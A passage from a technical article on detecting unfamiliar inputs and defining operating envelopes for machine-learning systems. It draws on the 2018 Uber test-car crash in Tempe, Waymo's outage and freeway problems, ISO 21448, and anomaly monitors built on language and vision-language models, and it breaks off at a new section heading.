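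To find out how much of the failure was avoidable, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the networks' internal values for both ordinary and foreign pictures. Even with foreign examples to learn from, which no real detector has, this "oracle" could not separate the hardest sets cleanly. With the largest network, pre-trained on internet-scale data, an error of more than 5% remained. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is a little strong because a non-linear classifier might separate the same values better, but it is a fair estimate of the limit for a simple score.

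The rest of the gap came mostly from internal values that did not help distinguish foreign images from the training data. Keeping only the relevant combinations of values raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot choose them without knowing what data will arrive.

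Even a perfect model of the training data would not solve the problem. Suppose ordinary inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring each input by its true density under the ordinary curve gives an AUROC of 0.86, because an ordinary input at −2 gets the same score as a foreign one at 2. The cruder rule "lower is more ordinary" describes the ordinary data less well but gives 0.92, because the foreign inputs happen to lie higher. As noted earlier, a score based on p(x) alone leaves out the comparison with q(x).

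Several popular remedies also had disappointing results. Training the network to be unsure about a collection of foreign pictures improved its detection of most new classes but cut its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", identified bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.

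The replies have mostly narrowed the claim. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a case where the benchmark was at fault. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The training data had included the "foreign" class, office memos, so the detector correctly scored memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Some reported failures may therefore come from mistakes in the test, though an audit of 24 standard pairs of data sets found no other leak of this kind.

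Balachandran then repeated the comparison with an oracle in 19 clean settings. The oracle, a classifier that had seen labelled foreign examples, separated them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. This agrees with Li and colleagues' view that the information is often present in the network but developers cannot know where to look for it.

Sometimes there is very little information to distinguish foreign inputs from familiar ones. *MOOD* (2026) tests detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that used no foreign examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Classifiers trained with such examples averaged only about 0.54. Detection was better where the model's error differed more between familiar and foreign materials.

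None of these papers shows that a detector built only from a classifier and its training data is reliable against any foreign input. Researchers can build good detectors for foreign inputs they can describe or collect. But if developers can describe an unwanted input, they can often write it into the envelope, and if they can collect wanted inputs, they can train on them. Li and colleagues therefore advise developers to decide first whether the network should detect a change or cope with it. For example, it should cope with a stop sign in the snow.

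### Three gaps between the world and the model

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, survey how detection fits into developing a safe system. They picture the world as a large region, the envelope as a smaller region inside it, and the part the model covers as a still smaller region with some holes. This gives three places where the model cannot be trusted. Their example is a road-sign detector for cars sold in Europe.

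| Gap | Example | Closest kind of input | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the envelope | A Chinese road sign | Outlier | Stop using the detector there |
| Inside the envelope, but too little data | A rare sign found in only a few training pictures | Out-of-distribution input | Collect more pictures |
| Covered by the data, but badly learned | A sign the model failed to learn because of its training settings | None of the three | Change the training |

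The match is imperfect in every row. The Chinese sign is an outlier only if the envelope has a parameter for the country or the type of sign. Otherwise, it is a novelty.

The rare sign occurred in the training set, so strictly it came from the training distribution. EASA might call it an edge case. A European sign introduced after the developers collected their pictures would be a better example of an out-of-distribution input. The developers would respond to either sign by collecting pictures of it, but a test set drawn from the training distribution could include only the rare one.

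The badly learned sign is in distribution, inside the envelope and outside the model scope. Developers can tell it from the rare sign by counting the training pictures that show it. If the sign appears in 12 pictures out of 50,000, they should look for more. If it appears in 2,000 and the model still misses it, more such pictures will probably not help, and they should check the labels and the training settings.

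This picture has only one boundary for the envelope, so it has no separate region for novelties. To show them, it would need one boundary for the envelope as written and another for the envelope as it should have been, with the novelties between the two. Hodge and colleagues discuss the difference between what a system is intended to do and what its specification covers, which they call a semantic gap, but they do not draw it.

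They also use "out-of-distribution" for all three gaps, which groups together problems that have little in common. Their list of causes of covariate shift includes rain heavier than the designers anticipated, a program that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit, and an American car imported to Britain. The heavy rain is an outlier, while the wrong temperature is an inlier if it falls within the permitted range. The imported car is an outlier if the envelope specifies the country. If it doesn't, the classification depends on whether it should have. Retraining would be the wrong response to at least the temperature error, which requires correcting the program.

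### Responding to a change of source

Suppose the stop-sign supplier starts selling the car in mountain towns, and the envelope is correct. A monitor that rejects 60% of snowy pictures will keep doing so all winter. The driver loses most of the detector's help, and nobody has measured the error rate on the 40% that the monitor accepts. Rejecting pictures may be a sensible precaution for a few days, but it doesn't improve the model or the evidence for it.

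The supplier first has to notice the change, and even a weak score can be enough for that. Suppose a score flags 5% of ordinary pictures and 8% of those from a new type of camera. A single flag is poor evidence that the camera has changed. But 2,000 independent pictures from the new camera would produce about 160 flags, whereas ordinary pictures would produce about 100, give or take 10. If the 2,000 pictures came from just 40 drives, with 50 nearly identical pictures from each, the evidence would be closer to that of 40 pictures. The expected number of flagged drives would rise only from 2 to about 3, which chance could easily explain. Engineers should therefore measure the sample size by the number of drives or places rather than the number of frames.

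They can also compare whole distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the methods in the survey, compares the shares of old and new pictures that fall below each value of a quantity such as brightness, and finds the largest difference. The right time window depends on the kind of change. Abrecht and colleagues mention seasons, ageing sensors and fashion, and a comparison of today with yesterday would miss most of these.

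Once engineers know that something has changed, they have to find out what. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that a detector should identify the kind of shift, because even changes of the same general type call for different interventions. If the new pictures are noisy because a batch of cameras is faulty, the supplier should replace the cameras, since training the network on the noise would only hide the fault.

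In a concept shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) stays the same but the correct label changes, for example if a new law gives an existing sign a different meaning. The shift can't be detected from the images alone, only by comparing the network's answers with the current rules.

The next step is to label a sample of the new pictures and measure the error rate. If the supplier's limit is 3% and the detector gets 10 of 500 snowy pictures wrong (2%), it may already be good enough, and the result becomes part of the evidence for using it in snow. If it gets 30 wrong (6%), the supplier needs to retrain it.

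Lee and colleagues propose a way to add a new class without retraining the network. Developers calculate the average internal values for the new class, update the shared covariance, and assign each picture to the class with the nearest average. This might work for scooters if the network already represents them differently from pedestrians. If their internal values overlap, as those of dogs and cats did in Li's experiment, the network has to learn new ones.

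Retraining can also make the detector worse in the old conditions. Suppose it changes the error rate from 1% to 1.3% in summer and from 4% to 1.5% in snow. If a tenth of all driving is in snow, the overall error rate stays at about 1.3%, even though the detector has improved greatly in snow and become slightly worse in summer. The supplier should test the two conditions separately and decide whether the trade-off is acceptable. As with the runways, the test pictures should come from different drives than the training pictures.

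The monitor also needs new tests, because a threshold that suited the old network may not suit the new one. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 networks of the same design, each trained differently, to measure how training affects detection. Snow can also no longer serve as an example of foreign input, because the new network has learned from it. Engineers who keep using it will repeat the mistake made with the office memos and conclude that a working monitor has failed.

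Hodge and colleagues say developers should return to the specification after such a change and update the envelope and the safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. Here the written limits can stay the same, since they always permitted snow on the verge. But EASA's definition of the envelope includes how often conditions occur, so a document that still describes a summer in one city would misstate where the car now drives.

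## Road vehicles and situations missing from the description

The description of an envelope can be incomplete even if all its written limits are right, because it can leave out something the system must be able to handle. The best-documented example is a collision in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

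The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with its own driving software. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists what the software detected from moment to moment, so we can ask what kind of input the pedestrian was.

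### What the software detected

The road was dry, it was not raining, and most of the street lamps were working. The woman was crossing from a wide median strip with brick paths that looked like a walkway, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The nearest crosswalk was about 115 m further on.

ATG's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. For example, the software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. Objects in the class "other" had no assigned goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions.

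| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
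| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, but it could have predicted her path without the right class. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 m from the median kerb. By 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left lane, roughly 3 m further on. At that pace she would cross the 4.1 m lane in about 2.3 seconds and reach the car's lane 1.6 seconds before impact, which closely matches the software's record. Extending a straight line through those two positions would have predicted the collision when the car was 74 m away, but the software could not do this because it kept discarding the first position.

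The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. ATG had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the human operator could take over. After it, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

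ATG's limit on how quickly braking could build up was probably more harmful than the one-second pause. Deceleration could increase by only 5 m/s² per second. With that limit and no pause, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that ATG adopted afterwards, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph. These are rough calculations from the recorded speeds, but they suggest that the seconds lost before the emergency mattered more than the pause.

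The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she looked up about one second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also found that ATG's poor assessment of safety risks contributed to the crash, and that ATG had switched off Volvo's emergency braking system. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

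### Every stated condition was met

ATG had restricted its tests in Tempe by route, speed, type of road, weather and road surface.

| Stated condition | On the night |
|---|---|
| A route that ATG had mapped in advance | Second lap of a mapped 11.2-mile loop |
| At most 45 mph | At most 44.8 mph in the last ten seconds |
| Urban and rural roads, no highways | A city street with a 45 mph limit |
| No heavy rain or snow | No rain or snow |
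| No accumulated snow on the road | Dry road |
| Any lighting | Night, with street lamps |

The input was therefore not an outlier, and checking these limits would not have stopped the car. The software also reported no sensor fault, so there is no reason to think that a wrong value happened to fall within the limits.

It is harder to tell whether she was out of distribution. That depends on how often the training examples included someone pushing a bicycle across a lane. The changes in her assigned class are weak evidence that she was, because a classifier can also switch between classes for an object that was in its training data.

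The conditions don't specify where pedestrians cross. The software could assign the goal of crossing only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it might still have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's speed and direction if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. The danger therefore arose when someone crossed away from a crosswalk and their appearance confused the classifier.

People at ATG knew about jaywalkers, the first half of that combination. The company trained its operators to watch for them and used motorised dummies to imitate them. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers when the software was driving, although the investigators wrote "occasionally" in their own analysis. ATG's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

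### Missing from the description but inside the envelope

The woman meets the first half of EASA's definition of a novelty, since she was within every limit in the written description and the description lacked a parameter. But a novelty must also belong outside the envelope once someone adds the missing parameter.

If ATG had added "where pedestrians cross" to its description, the correct range would have included places away from crosswalks, because a car that drives itself through a city has to cope with people who cross there. ATG could choose the weather in which it sent out a car, but not where people stepped into the road. Choosing quieter streets would not have helped much either. The city of Tempe later counted only 66 pedestrians in a day on this stretch, and a nearby concert probably raised that figure.

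The missing parameter's value was inside its correct range, R, but outside D, the part of R that the developers had designed for. Developers handle a novelty by writing R down and keeping the system within it, whereas here they had to extend D. The woman was not a mistaken outlier like the cargo aircraft either, because no written limit excluded her.

Most of ATG's later changes were of this kind. It added crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed. In ATG's simulation of the collision, software from September 2018 classified the woman correctly when she was 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

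There is still a reasonable case for calling the woman a novelty. *Defining the operating environment*, guidance by Hawkins from the University of York, starts from the conditions in which developers can demonstrate that a vehicle drives itself safely. ATG could not have demonstrated this for streets where people might cross anywhere. On this view, the correct operating environment for the March 2018 software excluded nearly every city street, and the woman was outside it.

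The "correct" envelope could describe either what the present version can do or what the finished product is for. The first reading is right for deciding whether to drive tomorrow. ATG stopped all its road tests the day after the collision, and when it resumed in December it drove only a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. The second reading is better for deciding what to build. If the developers had permanently excluded midblock crossings, they would have had no reason to teach the software about them.

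EASA's definition of a complete data set has a similar weakness. A data set is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole envelope, so one with no midblock crossings could count as complete if the envelope left them out. Hawkins warns that developers may overlook omitted conditions throughout the safety work. He recommends checking against published lists of road conditions, but adds that none guarantees completeness.

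One of those lists includes traffic laws and social norms, which might have prompted designers to ask whether pedestrians in Tempe would cross outside a crosswalk. Arizona law forbids pedestrians to cross between neighbouring intersections with traffic signals except at a marked crosswalk. A designer who consulted only the statute could have wrongly concluded that nobody would cross elsewhere, but any of ATG's operators could have told them that people did.

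### Triggering conditions

Carmakers use terms that fit the Tempe crash better. They divide hazards between two standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without any such fault.

Under ISO 21448, such a hazard arises when a specific condition of a scenario, called a triggering condition, sets off a functional insufficiency. The insufficiency can be in the specification or in the performance of a part. ISO's 2021 draft of the standard gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because of gaps in its specification, and notes that an insufficiency can be known or unknown.

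In Tempe, the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The system had no goal to assign to such pedestrians, which was an insufficiency of specification, and its unstable classification was an insufficiency of performance. The rule that discarded earlier positions was another insufficiency, and it caused the classifier's mistakes to produce a wrong prediction. Because one triggering condition can expose several weaknesses, engineers who stop after finding the first will leave the others uncorrected.

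*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that triggering conditions can lie inside the operating envelope. Finding such a condition does not alone determine whether the envelope should continue to include it. ISO 21448 lists modifying the system, restricting its function and handing over control as separate measures. For the car facing a stop sign in low sun, the supplier could install a camera that copes with glare, forbid use at certain sun angles or alert the driver. Calling the glare a novelty assumes that the supplier has chosen to forbid use at those angles.

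### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, which gives four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers reduce the risk of each scenario in area 2 and search for the unknown scenarios in area 3. Nobody can show that area 3 is empty. According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-testing standards body ASAM, the aim is to make further unknown and unsafe scenarios sufficiently unlikely. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that the remaining risk must meet acceptance criteria defined by the developers.

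Road mileage is a slow way to show this. If a car drives n miles without a certain kind of collision, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n per mile, at 95% confidence. Even if all 50,000 trips on the Tempe route had been full loops with the software driving, they would total 560,000 miles and rule out only rates above one collision in about 190,000 miles. To rule out a rate of one in 10 million miles, ATG would have needed 30 million collision-free miles, or about 2.7 million loops.

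Test drivers also hide a vehicle's hazardous behaviour by preventing its consequences. ATG's operators could mark each takeover on a tablet as critical or not. If engineers had sorted the takeovers by cause, a few dozen prompted by jaywalkers would have been more informative than thousands of uneventful miles.

Simulation is another way to search. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a program that writes scene layouts and runs them in a simulator. When the navigation software breaks a safety limit, the program flags the layout as an area 3 scenario. The layouts can include conditions such as clutter, a narrow passage or a hidden object. As with the collision-avoidance tests, the search can find unforeseen combinations of these conditions, but not a condition that the layouts cannot include.

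It is unclear which area the Tempe scenario belonged to before the collision. The operators knew that people crossed there, but identifying the hazard also required knowing that the software did not account for it. If the trainers knew the first fact and the designers knew the second, the company had enough information to put the scenario in area 2, but nobody may have combined the two. "Known" should therefore mean that an engineer has recorded the triggering condition together with the weakness it exposes.

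### How the road and aviation terms compare

| | EASA's terms | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers classify | An input | A scenario and how the vehicle behaves in it |
| Whether harm matters | Not for the definition of a novelty | Yes |
| Whether the case belongs inside the envelope | A novelty belongs outside | The developers decide afterwards |
| A wrong value due to a software error | Inlier | Outside the standard; a fault under ISO 26262 |
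| Data from a new source | Out of distribution | No separate area |

The carmakers' terms suit the Tempe case because they leave the developers free to choose the remedy, but they are less helpful in diagnosing the defect. If the stop-sign detector fails in low sun and also in snow, the carmakers' terms class both as triggering conditions. Under EASA's terms, low sun is a novelty and snow is an out-of-distribution input.

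An engineer can use the two vocabularies in turn, first describing the hazardous behaviour and what triggered it, then finding out whether a limit, a parameter or training data was missing. It is sensible to do both before deciding whether the system should avoid the situation or learn to handle it. If EASA wanted one term for all missing parameters, it could define a novelty as an input that reveals one, and drop the requirement that the input belongs outside.

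### Probing what a model has learned

Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a SAFECOMP 2024 position paper, that adding detail to the description of an operating domain will not solve the problem. People describe a road by its layout, signs and weather, while a network processes arrays of numbers, so its real limits may lie where no person would think to draw them. They cite the Tempe crash and a network that labelled street art on a building as a bus.

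They propose that developers first use the human description to design the model, then probe the trained model to find the domain in which it actually works. Safety engineers would look for ways to manage each gap, and would retrain the model only if the gap was dangerous enough and they had no better remedy.

Probing would probably have helped in Tempe. Suppose engineers simulate 500 crossings by people on foot and 500 by people pushing bicycles, varying the angle, distance and light. If the system changes its classification of the person more than twice in 20 of the crossings on foot and 310 of those with bicycles, the engineers have found a gap they would not have found from the description "urban roads, any lighting".

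But the missing goal and the discarded positions came from the design by ATG's engineers, not from anything a network had learned, and probing the classifier alone would not have revealed either. A design review could have found both, and so could a simulation of the whole car if it included someone crossing with a bicycle away from a crosswalk. Somebody still has to think of that case, or of a way to generate it, so probing does not remove the need for a human description.

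The advice to consider other remedies before retraining is sounder. If the software keeps an object's earlier positions, it can predict a path even when the classifier keeps changing the object's label. This helps with bicycles and with other objects that the classifier labels inconsistently, including ones nobody has thought of. A retrained classifier might recognise people with bicycles but still switch between labels for someone pushing a shopping trolley.

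Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible their approach is. Engineers would have to translate a model's internal behaviour into terms they can use in a safety analysis, and they might have to repeat the translation after each retraining, which could change the learned domain.

### Many dark traffic lights at once

All the missing parameters so far, from air temperature to where a pedestrian crosses, described the surroundings of one vehicle. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a missing parameter that extends beyond one vehicle's surroundings. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop. Yet Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that cars had stopped mid-ride across the city and disrupted traffic.

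Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars occasionally ask for confirmation before proceeding through a dark signal. The outage affected nearly a third of the city, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Confirmation requests spiked, a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

Waymo had clearly anticipated single dark signals, and it writes that the confirmation procedure "was effective during smaller outages", so the cars had also coped with several dark signals at once. The company had set up the procedure early in its deployment and began adapting it to the current size of its service only after the December outage. Its account suggests that it had not planned for an outage this large, though it does not say so directly.

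Invented figures show how the delay can arise. Suppose 20 people answer the requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they handle 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 50, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After a quarter of an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request waits nearly four minutes before someone starts to answer it. Cars that block an intersection also slow down the others, which can keep the queue from clearing.

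A car's camera could record the same picture of a dark signal in both cases. The missing parameter is the number of unanswered requests across the fleet, compared with the number of people available to answer them. It belongs in an envelope for the fleet, one level above the car's own. A monitor that receives only one car's data can't measure it, but a central computer can count the queue.

The backlog arose because the 7,000 crossings happened together. Spread evenly over a year, they would have come to about 19 a day and probably caused no backlog, so adding the yearly number of dark signals to the envelope would not have been enough.

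Stopping to wait for help, the usual response to an unexpected input, can also fail at this scale. It is generally a sensible precaution for one car, but hundreds of cars doing it at the same time can block a fire engine. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, instructed the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

With that pause, Waymo treated the outage as outside the envelope, at least for the day, but it chose to handle outages within the envelope in the longer term. It began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes some human checks. During the outage, police officers directed traffic at some intersections, where cars must follow the officer instead of the four-way-stop rule. Waymo should therefore test the update at such intersections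 as well as at empty ones.

ISO 21448 covers remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions, where this can lead to safety hazards. Engineers therefore have reason to examine the staffing and queue for remote assistance as well as the cameras. City officials have begun to ask for limits on operations too. After gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor called for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

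### Restricting the cars or changing the software

Waymo used the two remedies in turn when its cars had trouble with roadworks on freeways. In May 2026, videos appeared of the cars driving erratically through freeway construction zones, and the company suspended freeway service. At the end of July, Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reported that the cars would return to freeways within days, after a software update to improve how they handled construction and emergency closures.

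On 17 November, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the state had ordered Waymo's cars off freeways again. The company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

A robotaxi company can avoid freeway construction zones by keeping its cars off freeways, whereas ATG could not avoid pedestrians on city streets. The restriction is crude because it also excludes all the miles without roadworks, but it works immediately and does not rely on the car to recognise a construction zone in time. By November, Waymo had known about the problem for six months, so the parameter was no longer missing. Under ISO 21448, construction zones were a known hazardous scenario, and it was unclear whether the update had reduced the risk enough. Before the cars return a second time, the state could ask for results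 from construction zones that the engineers did not use to develop the fix.

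## Traffic lights on a truck and monitors that use language models

A Tesla's display once showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. The lights were real, but they were switched off and a truck was carrying them. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) call such a case a semantic anomaly, meaning that each object is familiar but the combination misleads the vehicle. The car's object detector was arguably right, since these were traffic lights. The important difference was whether a pole or a vehicle was holding them, which few engineers would think to make an envelope parameter.

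Like the pedestrian in Tempe, the truck carrying traffic lights is missing from the description, but the car should handle it, because a carmaker can hardly keep its cars away from trucks. As with a novelty, a monitor has to react to a condition that nobody wrote down, which Kaakai and colleagues doubted was possible in operation.

### Turning the scene into a question

Elhafsi and colleagues recreated the truck in CARLA, a driving simulator, and ran their monitor twice a second:

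1. An object detector searches the camera picture for descriptions on a list that the researchers wrote. The list pairs objects with phrases such as "near the road", so the output includes some context.
2. A program inserts the descriptions it finds into a fixed prompt, which sets out the job of a fault monitor for a self-driving car.
3. A language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, answers four questions about each object. Is it common to see while driving? Can it influence the vehicle? Can the vehicle drive safely near it? Can it cause unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvres?
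4. The model labels each object, and then the whole scene, as normal or anomalous.

The researchers compared these labels with the correct ones but did not connect the monitor to the car's controls.

The prompt also contains a worked example, in which a pedestrian's bright green balloon is an anomaly because the car might mistake it for a green light. This was a large hint, because the test included misleading traffic lights.

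| Drives | Anomalies detected | Ordinary observations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on a billboard or poster | 94% of 16 | 14% |
| Traffic light on a truck | 84% of 19 | 20% |
| Strange object, such as an elephant | 100% of 15 | 7% |
| Ordinary stop signs only | None present | 9% |
| Ordinary traffic lights only | None present | 46% |
| All drives | 92% of 50 | 22% |

At ordinary traffic lights, the monitor raised nearly one false alarm a second. The detection rates are also less impressive than they look, because an anomaly counted as detected if the monitor flagged it at least once while it was in view. On the drives with anomalies, the monitor flagged 12% of ordinary observations. A monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would detect 1 − 0.88¹⁰ = 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds, or ten observations.

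In a second, more convincing test, the researchers replaced the object detector's output with correct descriptions. The language model then detected all 50 anomalies and flagged only 8% of ordinary observations, so most of the original mistakes came from the detector's descriptions. For example, the detector sometimes reported a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard.

The language model also made mistakes. It flagged a building by the road, and it dismissed a stop sign on a billboard on the grounds that the car should be able to obey stop signs. Listing the same objects in a different order reversed both results.

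Two conventional out-of-distribution detectors found only 30% and 48% of the anomalies. But when the task was to find the object detector's errors on ordinary drives, the better of the two caught 80% and the language model caught 9%, at similar false-alarm rates. A developer who replaced one kind of monitor with the other would therefore catch more of one kind of problem and miss more of the other.

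The researchers also tried the idea on a simulated robot arm controlled by a neural network. They added objects that resembled the blocks or bowls in its task, and the language model flagged 86% of these scenes. It flagged 83% of the runs in which the arm failed, but also 90% of those in which it succeeded. The flags mostly agreed with human judgement about which scenes looked confusing, but they did not predict when the network would fail.

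### A fast check and a slower decision

Text-davinci-003 is now outdated, but the delay from querying a language model is still a problem. A year later, several of the same researchers addressed it in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) by running a fast check before the slow reasoning.

The fast check uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar descriptions point in similar directions. The robot stores the embeddings of its past ordinary observations e₁, …, e_N. It compares a new embedding e with each of them by the cosine of the angle between the two,

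(e · eᵢ) / (|e| |eᵢ|),

and keeps the highest value. If e is (0.6, 0.8) and the stored embeddings are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the cosines are 0.60 and 0.96, so the robot has seen something similar before. If even the highest cosine is below a threshold, the check flags an anomaly. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of the stored observations would fail when compared with the rest.

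A flag starts the slower stage, in which a language model receives a description of the scene and either lets the robot continue or chooses one of several prepared fallbacks, such as landing in a field. Meanwhile, a planner keeps the robot on a path from which it can still reach those fallbacks, which usually means slowing down. Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot will reach the chosen fallback if the answer arrives within the time allowed and the planner had a feasible plan at the start. The proof does not cover whether the language model chooses well.

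In 500 simulated drone scenarios, the drone always reached the chosen fallback, while an earlier planner that ignored the delay reached it in 23% of them. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer. When the researchers timed the parts for a real drone, the fast check took about 0.05 seconds, but GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. A drone may be able to hover for 18.9 seconds, but a car at 50 km/h would travel about 260 m in that time.

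On driving scenes from the earlier study, the best fast check detected 95% of anomalies and flagged 5% of ordinary scenes when given correct object descriptions. A version that computed embeddings directly from the pictures detected 86%, with the same false alarm rate. The researchers then rebuilt its stored experience using only routes on which no anomaly appeared. Its false alarm rate rose to 57%, because the other routes looked unfamiliar even when nothing was wrong. The fast check therefore has the same weakness as the detectors that rejected harmless changes in appearance.

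### Vision-language models since 2025

Newer monitors mostly use vision-language models, which take both pictures and text and so need no list of object descriptions. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues got the strongest results on real photographs in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025). They first asked more than 30 models simply whether a traffic scene was anomalous. GPT-5 detected 77% of the anomalies and took 28.7 seconds per picture.

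They then had models describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately before judging the whole scene. This raised the detection rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 62% to 90%. They also used this system to label thousands of photographs, had people correct many of the labels, and used the result to train a small model that responds in 0.08 seconds.

In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) propose running a vision-language model once or twice a second alongside the normal driving software, so that the model can hand control to a fail-safe system. They tested the model on clips from British hazard-perception practice tests.

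An unusual scene is harmless if the car responds correctly. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) therefore show a model video that stops before the outcome, ask it what the car should do, and compare its answer with what the car did. The monitor should raise an alarm if the car brakes for traffic lights carried on a truck, but not if it drives on past them. All the test videos are computer-generated.

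| Monitor | Anomalies detected | Ordinary cases flagged | Delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusnicki and colleagues, separate descriptions | 90% | 14% | 17.8 s | 250 m |
| Brusnicki and colleagues, small trained model | 91% | 3% | 0.08 s | 1 m |
| Runwal and colleagues | 77% | 47% | 0.49 s | 7 m |
| Adejumo and colleagues | 77% | 12% | 47 s | 650 m |

Each team used different scenes and its own definition of an anomaly, so the rows can't be read as a ranking. Adejumo's delay is a median from a close variant of the monitor. The false-alarm rates for Brusnicki's two systems follow from the published accuracy and detection rates on a test set that was half anomalous.

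The small trained model does well enough on the test set to seem usable in a car, but a larger share of its flags would be false on real roads, where anomalies are far rarer. If one picture in 1,000 is anomalous, the model would raise about 91 correct flags and 3,200 false ones in 100,000 pictures. Braking at every flag would be dangerous, so it would be safer for the car to slow down slightly or wait for several flags in a row.

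Slow answers are less of a problem at sea. The International Maritime Organization's draft code for autonomous ships would require these ships to detect whether they are within their operating envelope, enter a predefined fallback if they are not, and let a person take over at any time. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, used vision-language models to choose a short, cautious manoeuvre for the minutes or seconds before an operator takes over. Most human raters found the best model's choice acceptable in 27 of 40 harbour scenes, compared with 18 for always holding position. The model took about 16 seconds to answer, in which time the vessel would move only 8 m at the one knot it would keep to after an alert.

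The models were better at describing hazards than at choosing a path. They often missed the small flag that warns of divers, but sometimes recommended slowing down and keeping clear anyway. An operator who read only the advice might think the model had recognised the danger.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that generates new paths for a drone or a walking robot instead of selecting from prepared fallbacks, and keeps those paths away from places such as burning roofs or chemical spills. Designers therefore don't have to foresee every escape route, but something still has to trigger the fallback in time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that the time a diagnosis takes may itself cause a collision. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*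 (2026) found that the model that best classified the current situation did not always give the earliest warning, so accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a model.

### Whether the anomalies were really unforeseen

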